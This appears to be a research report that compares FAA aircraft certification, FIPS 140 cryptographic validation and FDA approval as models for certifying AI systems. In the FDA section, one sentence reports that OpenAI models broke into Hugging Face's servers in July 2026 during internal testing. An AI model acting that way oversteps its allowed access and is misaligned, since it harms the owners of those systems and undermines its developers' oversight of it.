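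Testing also gets stricter with each level. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys a brake only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, the tests must show that either condition alone can stop the brake from deploying. These tests are evidence of careful development, but no one can convert that evidence into a probability of failure.

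Machine learning does not fit this method. A neural network that recognises runways gets its behaviour from training images, and engineers cannot point to the part of the network that carries out a particular requirement. Running every line of code does not help much either, because a network uses largely the same lines for every image.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose behaviour is fixed before approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. It favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. The roadmap sets no requirements for applicants to meet, so a company that wants to put a neural network in an airliner still has to agree with the FAA on a means of compliance for its own project, and may face special conditions.

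The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along. In March 2024 it issued guidance for machine-learning systems that assist or work with a human. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on draft requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. The draft was general, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply it to particular fields. Both agencies are therefore still working out how to approve a single component with a narrow task, a much easier problem than approving a general-purpose model.

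### Tests and inspections

A test counts only if the tested object matches the design. The applicant must inspect every test article and sign a statement that it conforms to the drawings. FAA inspectors then check the features they consider critical. The FAA warns that nobody can tell whether flight-test data are valid if the aircraft does not match the design.

The applicant writes a plan for each test that gives the steps and the criteria for passing, and the FAA approves it in advance. An authorised witness watches at least the critical parts and signs a record that the applicant followed the plan. Engineering tests include dropping the landing gear, setting fire to materials and loading structures until they show fatigue.

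The company's pilots usually fly the flight tests first, and the company reports the results. The FAA reviews the report, chooses which tests to repeat, and authorises its own pilots to begin. It can also agree to fly some tests with the company. FAA operations specialists take part to judge how the aircraft will work in service and what training its crews will need. Boeing flight-tested the 737-8 with four aircraft for just over a year, in addition to ground and laboratory tests (Boeing, 2017).

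Test results need explanation, so the applicant also writes compliance reports that explain to the FAA how the evidence shows that the design meets each requirement. The FAA expects the evidence to show an "overwhelming likelihood" that the design complies. The applicant must also sign a statement that it has complied with all the requirements, and federal rules prohibit it from falsifying this statement.

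### What the FAA checks and what it delegates

The FAA does not have enough staff to examine everything. According to an FAA order, heavy workloads limit its involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". It therefore appoints private individuals, known as designees, to do some of its work. A designated engineering representative is an experienced engineer who may approve technical data in a speciality such as structures or engines, or recommend that the FAA approve it. Some representatives are employed by the applicant, and others are consultants. They must know the regulations as well as their technical field, and the FAA supervises them.

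The FAA can also delegate certification work to a whole company through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company sets up a unit of qualified employees who act for the FAA under a procedures manual that the FAA has approved. The company must give them enough authority to do the job and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. The company still pays them, and the 737 MAX later became the best-known example of how this arrangement can fail.

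For example, a form with the FAA's heading approves Boeing's *737NG/737MAX Enhanced Digital Flight Control System Certification Summary* (2019) as evidence that the 737-8 and 737-9 comply with the regulations. The box for the applicant and authorisation number lists "The Boeing Company" and the number of Boeing's own ODA. The approval covers only one project and the requirements in one certification plan.

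FAA staff sort the findings on each project into three groups:

- They accept some findings from designees without further review.
- They delegate others but may check them, with anything from a quick look to a full evaluation of the designee's methods.
- They make the rest themselves, including equivalent-safety findings and any others that are critical to safety or unusual. Special conditions also stay with the FAA.

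The applicant learns which findings the FAA has reserved for itself, but the FAA tells its staff not to reveal which of the delegated findings they plan to review. Staff can change that plan if they find mistakes elsewhere. The applicant therefore has a reason to do all the delegated work properly. AI testers could also keep secret which delegated work they plan to review.

The FAA has varied how much it delegates. In 2017, *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, published by the manufacturers' association GAMA, described a transition to "progressively less direct involvement" by the FAA. The aviation safety article *FAA Product Certification Process* says that at the end of this transition, the FAA accepts data without review by its own staff or designees if it has judged the applicant competent. By contrast, when the FAA approved the smaller 737-7 in August 2026, it said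 that it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, and had required design changes (FAA, 2026).

### Issuing the certificate

Under section 21.21, the applicant must show that the design complies, and the FAA must agree. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. This condition matters because a design can meet every written rule and still be dangerous.

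A board of FAA managers holds a final meeting to review any open issues. If the board is satisfied, the FAA signs the type certificate and has two weeks to finish its public data sheet. The inspection and test report, which also lists every change made to the prototype during testing, is due within 90 days. The FAA keeps the report on file, and the certificate holder gets a copy.

The FAA keeps the design records and the evidence permanently, or lets the company store them on its behalf. Either way, the FAA must have access to them, and nobody may destroy them.

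### Reading the 737's data sheet

The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2018) covers the 737 family from the 737-100 of 1967 to the 737-8 and 737-9. The FAA has since revised it, but the October 2018 edition shows how a data sheet works. Its first page lists the certificate number, the revision, the date, the models, the holder and the revision number of every page. Each model then has its own section. The table shows the main entries for the 737-100.

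| Field | What the data sheet gives | What a stranger can check |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The Boeing Company, Renton | Who answers for the design |
| Model and approval date | 737-100, 15 December 1967 | Whether the certificate covers a model, and since when |
| Engines | Two Pratt and Whitney JT8D engines, in six versions | Whether an engine is allowed, and the number of its own type certificate |
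| Engine ratings | Take-off thrust of 14,000 to 15,500 pounds for five minutes | The approved figures |
| Speeds, weights and balance | A reference to the flight manual | Very little without the manual |
| Serial numbers | Individual numbers and ranges, such as 19768–19772 | Whether a particular aircraft is eligible |
| Notes | Among others, a landing-gear life of 81,000 flights at stated weights | Whether an operator's records are within the limit |

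The certification basis, another required field, lists the regulations and their versions, along with all special conditions, exemptions and equivalent-safety findings. Readers can use it to look up the regulations and see where the FAA made an exception.

FAA staff may not use marketing names in a type certificate data sheet, so Boeing's 737 MAX 8 appears only as the 737-8. Serial numbers link individual aircraft to the approval. AI developers often sell successive versions of a model under one name, so an AI certificate would need an equally strict identifier.

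Certifiers differ in how much they publish about the same aircraft. For the 737-100, the FAA refers readers to the flight manual for the maximum weights, while EASA (2025) lists a maximum take-off weight of 58,105 kg for the 737-100 and 737-200. EASA notes that the manual gives the approved weight of each aircraft. It also states that a 737-300 may carry up to 149 passengers, and that Boeing used three cabin crew to show that this number could evacuate.

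EASA publicly identifies the design by the number of a Boeing drawing, 65-73701, but the drawing is not public. Drawings, calculations and test reports belong to the company, and the FAA may not give them to anyone without the company's written permission. An outsider can therefore find out what the FAA approved and under which rules, but has to trust the judgment of the FAA and its designees that the evidence was good enough.

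### From an approved design to an aircraft in service

A manufacturer needs a production certificate or another production approval to show that its factory can build the design correctly, because a type certificate does not show this. If the manufacturer has a type certificate but no production certificate, an FAA representative must inspect each new aircraft in detail and check how it flies before the aircraft can get an airworthiness certificate. If the manufacturer has a production certificate, the FAA relies more on the factory's quality system.

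In August 2026, the FAA amended the type certificate to include the 737-7 and, on the same day, updated Boeing's production approval so that the company could start making the aircraft. The FAA says its inspectors stay at Boeing's factories to watch the work.

The time from application to certificate varies widely. The 737-8 took a little over five years, but the 737-7, a smaller member of the same family, took much longer. The FAA described "almost a decade" of review, while *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight* (Goytia, 2026) dates the start of the review to 2018 and reports more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground testing. Part of the delay came from the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had to redesign the system before the FAA would approve the aircraft.

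## How a cryptographic module is validated under FIPS 140

A FIPS 140 validation usually covers less of a product than a type certificate does. A cryptographic module may be a software library inside a web server or a chip inside a disk drive, though in some network equipment it is the whole device.

### The module and its boundary

Before testing starts, the vendor must define the module's boundary. Testers examine what lies inside it and the interfaces through which keys and data pass, but not the application that calls the module. A tight boundary saves the vendor time and money but leaves more of the finished product unexamined.

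According to NIST, the federal requirement to use validated modules also covers modules that contractors operate for an agency. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules extend the requirement to defence contractors, as Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. Hospitals and financial firms also buy validated modules.

### The standard and its four levels

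The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, it takes its technical requirements from one international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its test methods from another, ISO/IEC 24759. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together, may add, change or delete individual tests and evidence requirements. A certifier for AI models could likewise adopt an international standard and change individual tests without waiting for the standard's next edition.

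The requirements cover eleven areas: the module's specification; its interfaces; roles, services and authentication; software and firmware security; the operating environment; physical security; non-invasive security; management of keys and other sensitive values; self-tests; life-cycle assurance; and mitigation of other attacks. Non-invasive attacks work without opening the module, for example by inferring a key from the power a chip draws. Life-cycle assurance covers how the vendor designs, delivers and maintains the module.

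Each area can earn one of four levels, and the lowest becomes the module's overall level.

| Level | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, correctly implemented; a software library with no physical protection can qualify |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show whether somebody has tampered with the module |
| 3 | A mechanism that erases the keys when somebody opens the cover |
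| 4 | Protection against attacks that use extreme temperatures or voltages |

The encryption algorithm may be the same at every level, but much of what the higher levels add protects against people with physical access to the module. A software library on a guarded server may therefore need only Level 1, while a device carried in a coat pocket needs a higher level.

### From algorithm tests to a certificate

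Google, for example, has a contract with Geomys to get the cryptographic module of its Go programming language validated at least once a year. For each validation, the developers freeze the module's code as a new version, according to Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance*.

In the algorithm tests, NIST supplies inputs, the module computes the outputs, and NIST compares them with the right answers. Version 1.26.0 of the Go module had its algorithm certificate by February 2026. Such a certificate shows only that the module calculates correctly, so a module could pass and still leave its keys where an attacker can read them.

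**Entropy validation.** Keys need unpredictable random input, called entropy, because an attacker who can guess the input can guess the key. NIST validates the entropy source separately, and the laboratory cannot submit the module until NIST has issued the entropy certificate. In 2025, Geomys' laboratory told the company that the queue for this step, which used to move quickly, had grown to as much as three months. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 March update* (2026) announced that NIST had issued the certificate after "quite a bit of back and forth", partly over how the source used certain memory instructions and partly over the exact names of the systems it ran on.

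**Laboratory testing.** An accredited private laboratory tests the whole module against the standard. For example, a module must check its own integrity when it starts, so a tester can alter the software and confirm that it does not run. To save time, the Go module's laboratory began algorithm and functional testing while the entropy application was still pending at NIST.

The laboratory sends its results to the CMVP with a draft security policy, a public document that describes the module and how to use it. Officials read the package and send comments, and the laboratory answers them, sometimes after consulting the vendor. When the two sides agree, the CMVP issues the validation and adds it to the public database.

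Geomys planned to submit version 1.26.0 in late March 2026, and the module was on the CMVP's public list by early May. A new Go certificate, #5581, followed in November, most likely for this version. If so, the government's part took seven to eight months.

FAA pilots fly an applicant's aircraft themselves, but the CMVP judges mainly on paper. It therefore depends heavily on the quality of the laboratories.

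### What the programme asks of testers

A laboratory must be accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is also part of NIST. The general requirements come from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which covers matters such as impartiality, staff competence, equipment and records. NVLAP's Handbook 150-17 adds requirements for cryptographic testing. Assessors visit the laboratory, and proficiency checks test whether its staff can do the work in practice.

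Individual testers must also pass an exam. NIST added FIPS 140-3 to the exam in July 2020, more than two months before the CMVP accepted its first FIPS 140-3 submissions. An AI programme could likewise examine its testers before accepting submissions, though it would have to rewrite the exam much more often.

### Reading a certificate

OpenSSL is a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025) covers one component of the library, and its public entry gives buyers most of the information a certificate should provide.

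| Field | Entry | What it means for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Module name | OpenSSL FIPS Provider | The validation does not cover the rest of OpenSSL |
| Standard and status | FIPS 140-3, active | Agencies may buy it for new systems |
| Sunset date | 10 March 2030 | The last day on the active list, unless something changes earlier |
| Overall level | 1 | No physical protection |
| Exceptions | Physical and non-invasive security not applicable; life-cycle assurance at Level 3 | One area scored above the overall level |
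| Caveat | Valid in approved mode; no assurance about the strength of generated keys | The buyer must configure the module properly and supply good randomness |
| Approved algorithms | More than 70 entries | Anything not on the list is outside the validation |
| Validation history | Acumen Security, March 2025; Lightship Security, November 2025 | Which laboratory did the initial work and which the update |

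A module that takes its randomness from outside its boundary may produce weak keys even when it works correctly, so its certificate carries an easily overlooked caveat that the CMVP gives no assurance of their strength. The caveat in the November Go certificate is narrower, withholding assurance only for keys that come from outside the module or that the module derives using such keys. By then Geomys had built an entropy source into its module, as the CMVP in effect requires for submissions made after 2025.

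The entry for #4985 leaves out the exact version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it, but a buyer can find both in the security policy. The title page of OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023), a first draft, gives the version as 3.1.2. Some vendors are more exact. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025) gives the version as 3.0.7-b27cdeb3ba51be46, which identifies a single build of the software.

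Older entries put this information on the certificate page. NIST's *Certificate #4282*, for an earlier OpenSSL module, lists versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 and twelve tested configurations. The laboratory used one Dell laptop and two Apple desktop computers with various operating systems, and tested each combination with and without the processor's built-in cryptographic acceleration (PAA). One configuration is listed as "Debian 11.5 running on Dell Inspiron 7591 with Intel i7 (x64) with PAA".

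The Go Blog explains that a module complies only on an operating environment that the laboratory tested or that the vendor has "affirmed", meaning the vendor takes responsibility for the claim that the module works there. Vendors can also pay to have more environments tested. In May 2025, wolfSSL, another maker of cryptographic software, got CMVP approval to add 25 environments to an existing certificate.

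These details matter to users because a version close to a validated one is not itself validated. OpenSSL's *README-FIPS* tells them to build the module only from versions that have a certificate and to follow the security policy's instructions. It also says that validation takes too long to repeat for every minor release. An AI developer that changes its model every few weeks would have the same problem.

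A valid certificate does not entitle a vendor to sell to the government. The CMVP validates modules from any company in any country, but a 2018 law restricts federal agencies' business with certain named companies, as NIST's *Archived Notices* warn. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker named in the law, had a module under review in November 2026. Validation would attest to the quality of the module's cryptography but would not lift the purchasing ban.

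### The public lists

A module can pass through several public lists. While a laboratory is testing it, it may appear on a list of implementations under test. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) recorded 233 such implementations in June. The module moves to the in-process list after the laboratory submits its report, and to the active list after validation.

A module on the active list may later move to the historical or the revoked list. NIST introduced the five-year limit on active validations in February 2017. A rule change can end an active validation sooner. When certain older key-encryption methods lost their approval at the end of 2017, the CMVP moved the modules that used them to the historical list.

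The in-process list also tells readers whose turn it is to act, which is unusual for a government queue. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) contained 181 modules and named 172 of them:

| Stage | Named modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 13 |
| Under review | 69 |
| The CMVP must respond to comments | 19 |
| The laboratory must respond to comments | 52 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to resubmit | 13 |
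| Fee outstanding, or nearly finished | 6 |

All the modules under review had entered that stage on or after 30 July, but one set of Cisco routers had been waiting for its laboratory's response since January. Some of the delays that vendors blame on the government's queue may therefore come from their own side.

### Fees and waiting times

The laboratory must pay the government's fee before the review can begin. Under the latest schedule in NIST's archive, from October 2018, NIST charged $8,000 for a new module at Level 1 and $10,000 at the other levels. It could charge $3,000 or $4,000 more if a report needed extra time because it was complex or poor, which gave laboratories a reason to submit clean reports. Current fees may well be higher, and the vendor must also pay for the laboratory's work.

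The total wait has often been long. OpenSSL began the validation of version 3.1.2 in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025, according to OpenSSL (2025). Version 3.5 received its certificate about 19 months after its release in April 2025, a period that includes preparation and laboratory work as well as the government's review.

NIST has tried several ways to shorten the queue:

- It drops stalled projects. Under a policy in NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*, modules come off the testing list after 18 months, and a module without a validation two years after submission has to start again and pay a new fee.
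- In 2024 it began to issue interim validations, which followed a lighter review and lasted two years instead of five.
- Its cybersecurity centre has been working with industry on automation, so that laboratories can submit evidence in a form that software can check.

The queue seems to have shortened. hackidle, an unofficial copy of NIST's data, listed 331 modules in process in April 2026, and NIST listed 181 in November. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from these measures and how much from a drop in new submissions.

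Even seven months would be a long time for a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by the start of December the UK institute had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

The CMVP stopped accepting new modules under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022. It scheduled all remaining certificates, however recent, to move to the historical list in September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 21 September and updated two days later, gives 21 September as the date of the move.

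The modules still worked, and the CMVP had said in advance that agencies could keep buying and using historical modules for existing systems but should not include them in new purchases. The change also affected other certifiers, such as the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which had to decide what to do about voting systems that contained historical modules. *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules*, a policy memorandum the EAC issued in June 2026, describes the transition as a challenge for the EAC's testing.

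Buyers who wanted the newest cryptography had few validated modules to choose from. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, examined 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December. Only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two algorithms that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The CMVP had issued six of the eight software certificates covering ML-DSA in November. Browsers already used post-quantum methods to agree on keys, so ordinary users had protection that many federal systems could not yet adopt.

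A drawback of certification is that a rule limiting buyers to validated products also keeps them from using better products that are still in the queue. Hurst points out that a customer may still have to wait after the certificate arrives, because the company that built the module into its product has to test and release an update.

### The USB drives that opened without a password

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS reported that it could read encrypted USB drives without the password. At least three affected models had FIPS 140-2 certificates, including SanDisk and Verbatim drives with "FIPS Edition" in their names.

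The drives encrypted data with 256-bit AES, a strong and widely used algorithm. SySS unlocked them without breaking the encryption. It examined the Windows program used to enter the password and found that, after any correct password, the program sent the same string of characters to every drive of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that changed the program in the computer's memory so that it sent the string whatever the user typed, which unlocked the drive.

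Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) quotes NIST's first response that the fault appeared to be in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module NIST had certified. If so, the certificate was accurate, because the laboratory had tested the module in the drive, and the password program ran on the user's computer, outside the module's boundary.

The defence is correct but incomplete, because the drive also accepted a universal unlocking code, and the vendor itself had drawn the boundary that left out the password check. Customers bought the encrypted drive to keep strangers from reading their files, but nobody had tested whether the complete product did that. NIST seems to have recognised the problem, since it said it was investigating whether to change its certification process.

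In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, Schneier (2010) put much of the blame on how people read certificates. He wrote that Level 2 meant only that the product used certain good algorithms and had some resistance to tampering, but that marketing departments encouraged customers to take it as proof of security.

AI developers often use separate software to screen a model's requests and answers. If a certificate covered only the model, a fault in the screening software could let dangerous answers through while the certificate remained accurate. If the certificate also covered the screening software, the developer would have to name the exact version of each.

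SanDisk and Verbatim corrected the fault with software updates, and Kingston recalled its affected drives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston's drives had certificates, but Route Fifty reports that they did not. NIST had not revoked any of the certificates when Route Fifty published its article in January 2010.

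## How the FDA approves drugs and medical devices

An FDA approval covers a product for a stated use, so a company cannot market a drug for one condition based on evidence that it helps with another. Novo Nordisk, for example, sells the drug semaglutide under two names. The FDA approved Ozempic in 2017 for type 2 diabetes and Wegovy in 2021 for weight loss, after separate trials and with different maximum doses.

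The labelling is part of the approval. For a prescription drug, it is a long document that gives the approved uses, the doses, the risks, the patients who should not take the drug and the main trial results. The company proposes the wording and the FDA must agree to it. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, because the FDA does not regulate medical practice, but the company may not promote those uses. An AI certificate tied to stated uses would have the same limit, because it could restrict what the developer claims but not what customers do.

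Whether a drug is safe enough also depends on what it is used for. A cancer patient may accept side effects that would rule out a headache pill, so the FDA weighs risks against benefits for the patients named in the labelling.

### Permission to test a drug on people

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must submit an investigational new drug application to the FDA. The application contains the results of laboratory and animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, the plan for the first trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. The FDA has 30 days to object. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the animal studies do not support the proposed dose. If the FDA does not object, the trial may start.

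The FDA controls dangerous tests as well as sales. Executive Order 14409 gives no agency similar power over AI developers, even though AI models can also do harm during testing. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were still in internal testing.

Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and show how the body handles the drug and which doses people tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, so that the company can see whether it seems to work and choose a dose. Phase 3 trials involve several hundred to several thousand patients and provide most of the evidence for the application.

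The company normally meets FDA staff before phase 3 to discuss the design of the trials. It can also ask for a written agreement on a trial's design and planned analysis. Once the trial has begun, the FDA may abandon the agreement only if it discovers a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. Like the FAA's certification basis, the agreement protects the applicant from new requirements during an expensive programme.

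### Substantial evidence

Until 1962, US law required companies to show only that a drug was safe. Congress then required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness as well, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including trials in people. Such experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from the results that the drug has the effect its labelling claims.

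Under FDA regulations, an adequate trial must make a valid comparison, for example with patients who take a placebo. The groups must be alike at the start, so researchers usually assign patients at random. Researchers must also limit bias, often by concealing who receives the drug, and must measure and analyse the outcome reliably.

The FDA has traditionally asked for two such trials, because a useless drug can look good in one by luck. Under the usual statistical threshold, the chance of this is about 1 in 40. The chance that it happens in two trials is much smaller:

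1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

Multiplying the two trials' chances of error works only if the trials fail independently, as with an aircraft's main and backup instruments. Two trials that measure the outcome in the same faulty way could easily both be wrong. Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept a single trial with confirmatory evidence.

The FDA does not require a company to explain how its drug works. The labelling of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, says that its mechanism is unknown. This makes drug approval a closer precedent for AI than the certification of aviation software, where engineers must trace each requirement to particular code. An AI certifier could likewise require good evidence of a model's effects without a full explanation of how it works, but it would first have to specify the effects and the conditions of use.

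### From application to decision

The application for approval contains the trial reports, data on individual patients, the animal studies, manufacturing details and the proposed labelling. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

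Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists on the FDA's staff each review their part of the application. The statisticians can rerun the company's analyses on the patient data, so they do not have to rely on its report. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the trial sites.

In difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee meets in public, hears from the company, FDA staff and members of the public, and usually votes. The FDA does not have to follow its advice. In November 2020, one committee voted on whether a single favourable trial could serve as primary evidence that Biogen's drug Aduhelm was effective against Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA nevertheless approved Aduhelm in June 2021, under a procedure for serious diseases that allows approval based on an effect "reasonably likely"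 to predict a benefit to patients. For Aduhelm, that effect was a reduction in amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain.

The review ends with an approval letter or a complete response letter, which lists the reasons the FDA cannot approve the application in its current form. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing.

### Three routes for devices

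The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three classes of device, for low, moderate and high risk. Makers of devices in every class must register, report harmful events and follow quality rules, unless an exemption applies. The table lists the additional requirements for each of the three main routes to market.

| Route | Suitable devices | What the company must show | Usual evidence | Standard fee | FDA's goal for review |
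|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device lawfully on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | A comparison and laboratory tests, sometimes clinical data | $28,653 | 90 days |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | That general rules, with special ones if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Laboratory tests, often clinical data | $191,020 | 150 days |
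| PMA | High risk | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective | Clinical trials, laboratory tests and a review of manufacturing | $636,732 | 180 days |

The fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply until 30 September 2027. Qualifying small businesses pay about a quarter of the standard fee. The review goals come from RAPath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*. They don't count the time the FDA spends waiting for a company to answer questions, so the total time can be much longer.

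For a 510(k), the FDA first checks that the new device has the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA rules prohibit companies from presenting a 510(k) clearance as official approval, but people often ignore the distinction. For example, Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* uses "approved" for a list on which only 21 devices have premarket approval.

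A successful De Novo request creates a new type of device, which later applicants can use as a predicate. The FDA publishes the new type in the Federal Register with any special controls, such as required tests or warnings. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the device centre's announcements, lists notices for heart-monitoring software based on machine learning in September and for a type of AI imaging software in June. Special controls serve much the same purpose as the FAA's special conditions, but they also bind later applicants with the same type of device.

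### Duties of the companies that run the trials

The company seeking approval normally pays for the trials, and it may run them itself or hire a research firm. The doctors who treat the participants usually work at hospitals and clinics. Because the company stands to gain a lot from a good result, much of the law governs how it may produce the evidence.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must approve a trial before it begins. The board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can demand changes or stop the trial. Participants must normally give informed consent. The company also needs the FDA's permission for a device trial that poses a significant risk.

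Under the rules of good clinical practice, the company must choose qualified investigators, monitor their work and make sure they follow the study plan. It must tell the FDA within 15 days about serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. Investigators must disclose financial interests, such as shares in the company. Separate rules on good laboratory practice cover animal safety studies and require a quality-assurance unit independent of the people who conduct the study.

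Companies must also register most trials after phase 1 on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government registry, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Each entry lists the outcomes the researchers plan to measure. Results are normally due within a year after the researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome, though a company can delay them while a product awaits its first approval. Outsiders can therefore notice when a trial goes unreported or its main outcome changes. An AI certifier that required developers to register safety tests in advance could check whether it had received all the results or only the good ones.

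Investigators must keep a drug trial's records for at least two years after approval. FDA inspectors can compare the patients' original records with the data in the application. The agency can bar investigators from testing drugs and devices if they repeatedly or deliberately break the rules.

### Accredited outside reviewers

For some low- and moderate-risk devices, a company can send its 510(k) submission to an accredited private reviewer instead of directly to the FDA. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide. The company pays the reviewer, and the FDA charges no fee. The agency publishes the reviewers' accreditation status and performance figures.

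An outside reviewer for the FDA does a first version of the officials' own work without testing anything, whereas a FIPS 140 laboratory tests the product and leaves the judgement to officials. Using outside reviewers saves the government time only if FDA staff trust the review enough not to repeat it. A separate FDA scheme accredits laboratories to test devices for things like electrical safety and the effects of materials on the body.

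An AI programme could have some outside firms run the tests and others review applications. No firm should do both for the same model, since it would be reviewing its own tests.

### What the public can read

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the law requires it to publish a summary of its review within 48 hours and most of the review file within 30 days. The summary must record important disagreements among the staff. Managers may not alter a scientific reviewer's finished review. They can overrule it, but only in a separate document.

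Aduhelm's file contains the approval letter, the labelling, each specialist group's reviews and senior officials' memos explaining their decision. A reader can learn that Biogen stopped both large trials, which had nearly identical designs, in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. Later data showed a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. The clinical reviewers were favourable, but the statistical reviewer found the evidence insufficient.

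Readers could also compare the labelling with the trials. The first version covered Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The FDA approved narrower wording a month later. The public file let outsiders see what the dispute over Aduhelm was about, although it did not settle it.

The public usually gets less information about devices. A PMA comes with a fairly detailed "summary of safety and effectiveness data", while a 510(k) summary is often only a few pages long. For example, the FDA's six-page *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a diabetes app, specifies that the app gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, following a treatment plan set by their healthcare provider, and is not for people with type 1 diabetes. The predicate is an older product called the d-Nav System.

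The FDA gives much less information about the evidence. The entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable". UpDoc studied whether patients and healthcare providers could use the app safely, and the FDA found the results adequate, but the summary does not give the number of participants or the mistakes they made. The summary also describes the software documentation as acceptable without giving any test results. A doctor can see what the FDA cleared and the broad reasons for its decision, but cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

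The FDA received the app's submission on 29 September 2025 and decided on 23 December, 85 days later, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The agency classifies the app as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for devices that predict lung function.

The FDA does not disclose trade secrets, confidential commercial information or anything that identifies a patient. Manufacturing methods and most of the data in a device submission therefore remain secret. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency releases summaries for AI devices but omits most of what the companies submitted.

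### The publication of rejection letters

The FDA traditionally published complete response letters only after it had approved the drug. If a company abandoned its application, outsiders might know only what the company had chosen to announce. On 10 July 2025 the agency released more than 200 letters in the name of "radical transparency". All of them concerned drugs or biological products that it had later approved, and most were already in the published review files, as Wicks and Butler pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (2025).

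A second release on 4 September 2025 made a bigger difference, because the FDA published 89 new letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters soon after sending them. The FDA plans to release letters about withdrawn or abandoned applications in batches, after removing commercial secrets and personal information, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters*.

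The FDA's new practice of publishing complete response letters (CRLs) promptly after rejecting a drug may violate the agency's own disclosure regulations, according to a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. Those regulations generally keep even the existence of an unapproved application confidential unless the company has already made it public.

The letters help readers tell a rejected drug from one whose maker never applied, and they give other companies examples of inadequate evidence. The new policy does not cover devices, and the 510(k) database lists only successful submissions.

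### AI-enabled devices in 2026

By September 2026, the FDA's public list contained 1,614 AI-enabled devices, according to Mesko. Of these, 1,553 had reached the market through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* gives the shares as 96.2%, 2.5% and 1.3%. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology.

Few of these devices have been through the kind of trial a new drug needs. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for the devices authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and three had evaluations of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed some studies, and software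 that measures an organ on a scan may not need a trial that measures survival. Still, the result is not surprising, because most devices have to show only that they are equivalent to an older one.

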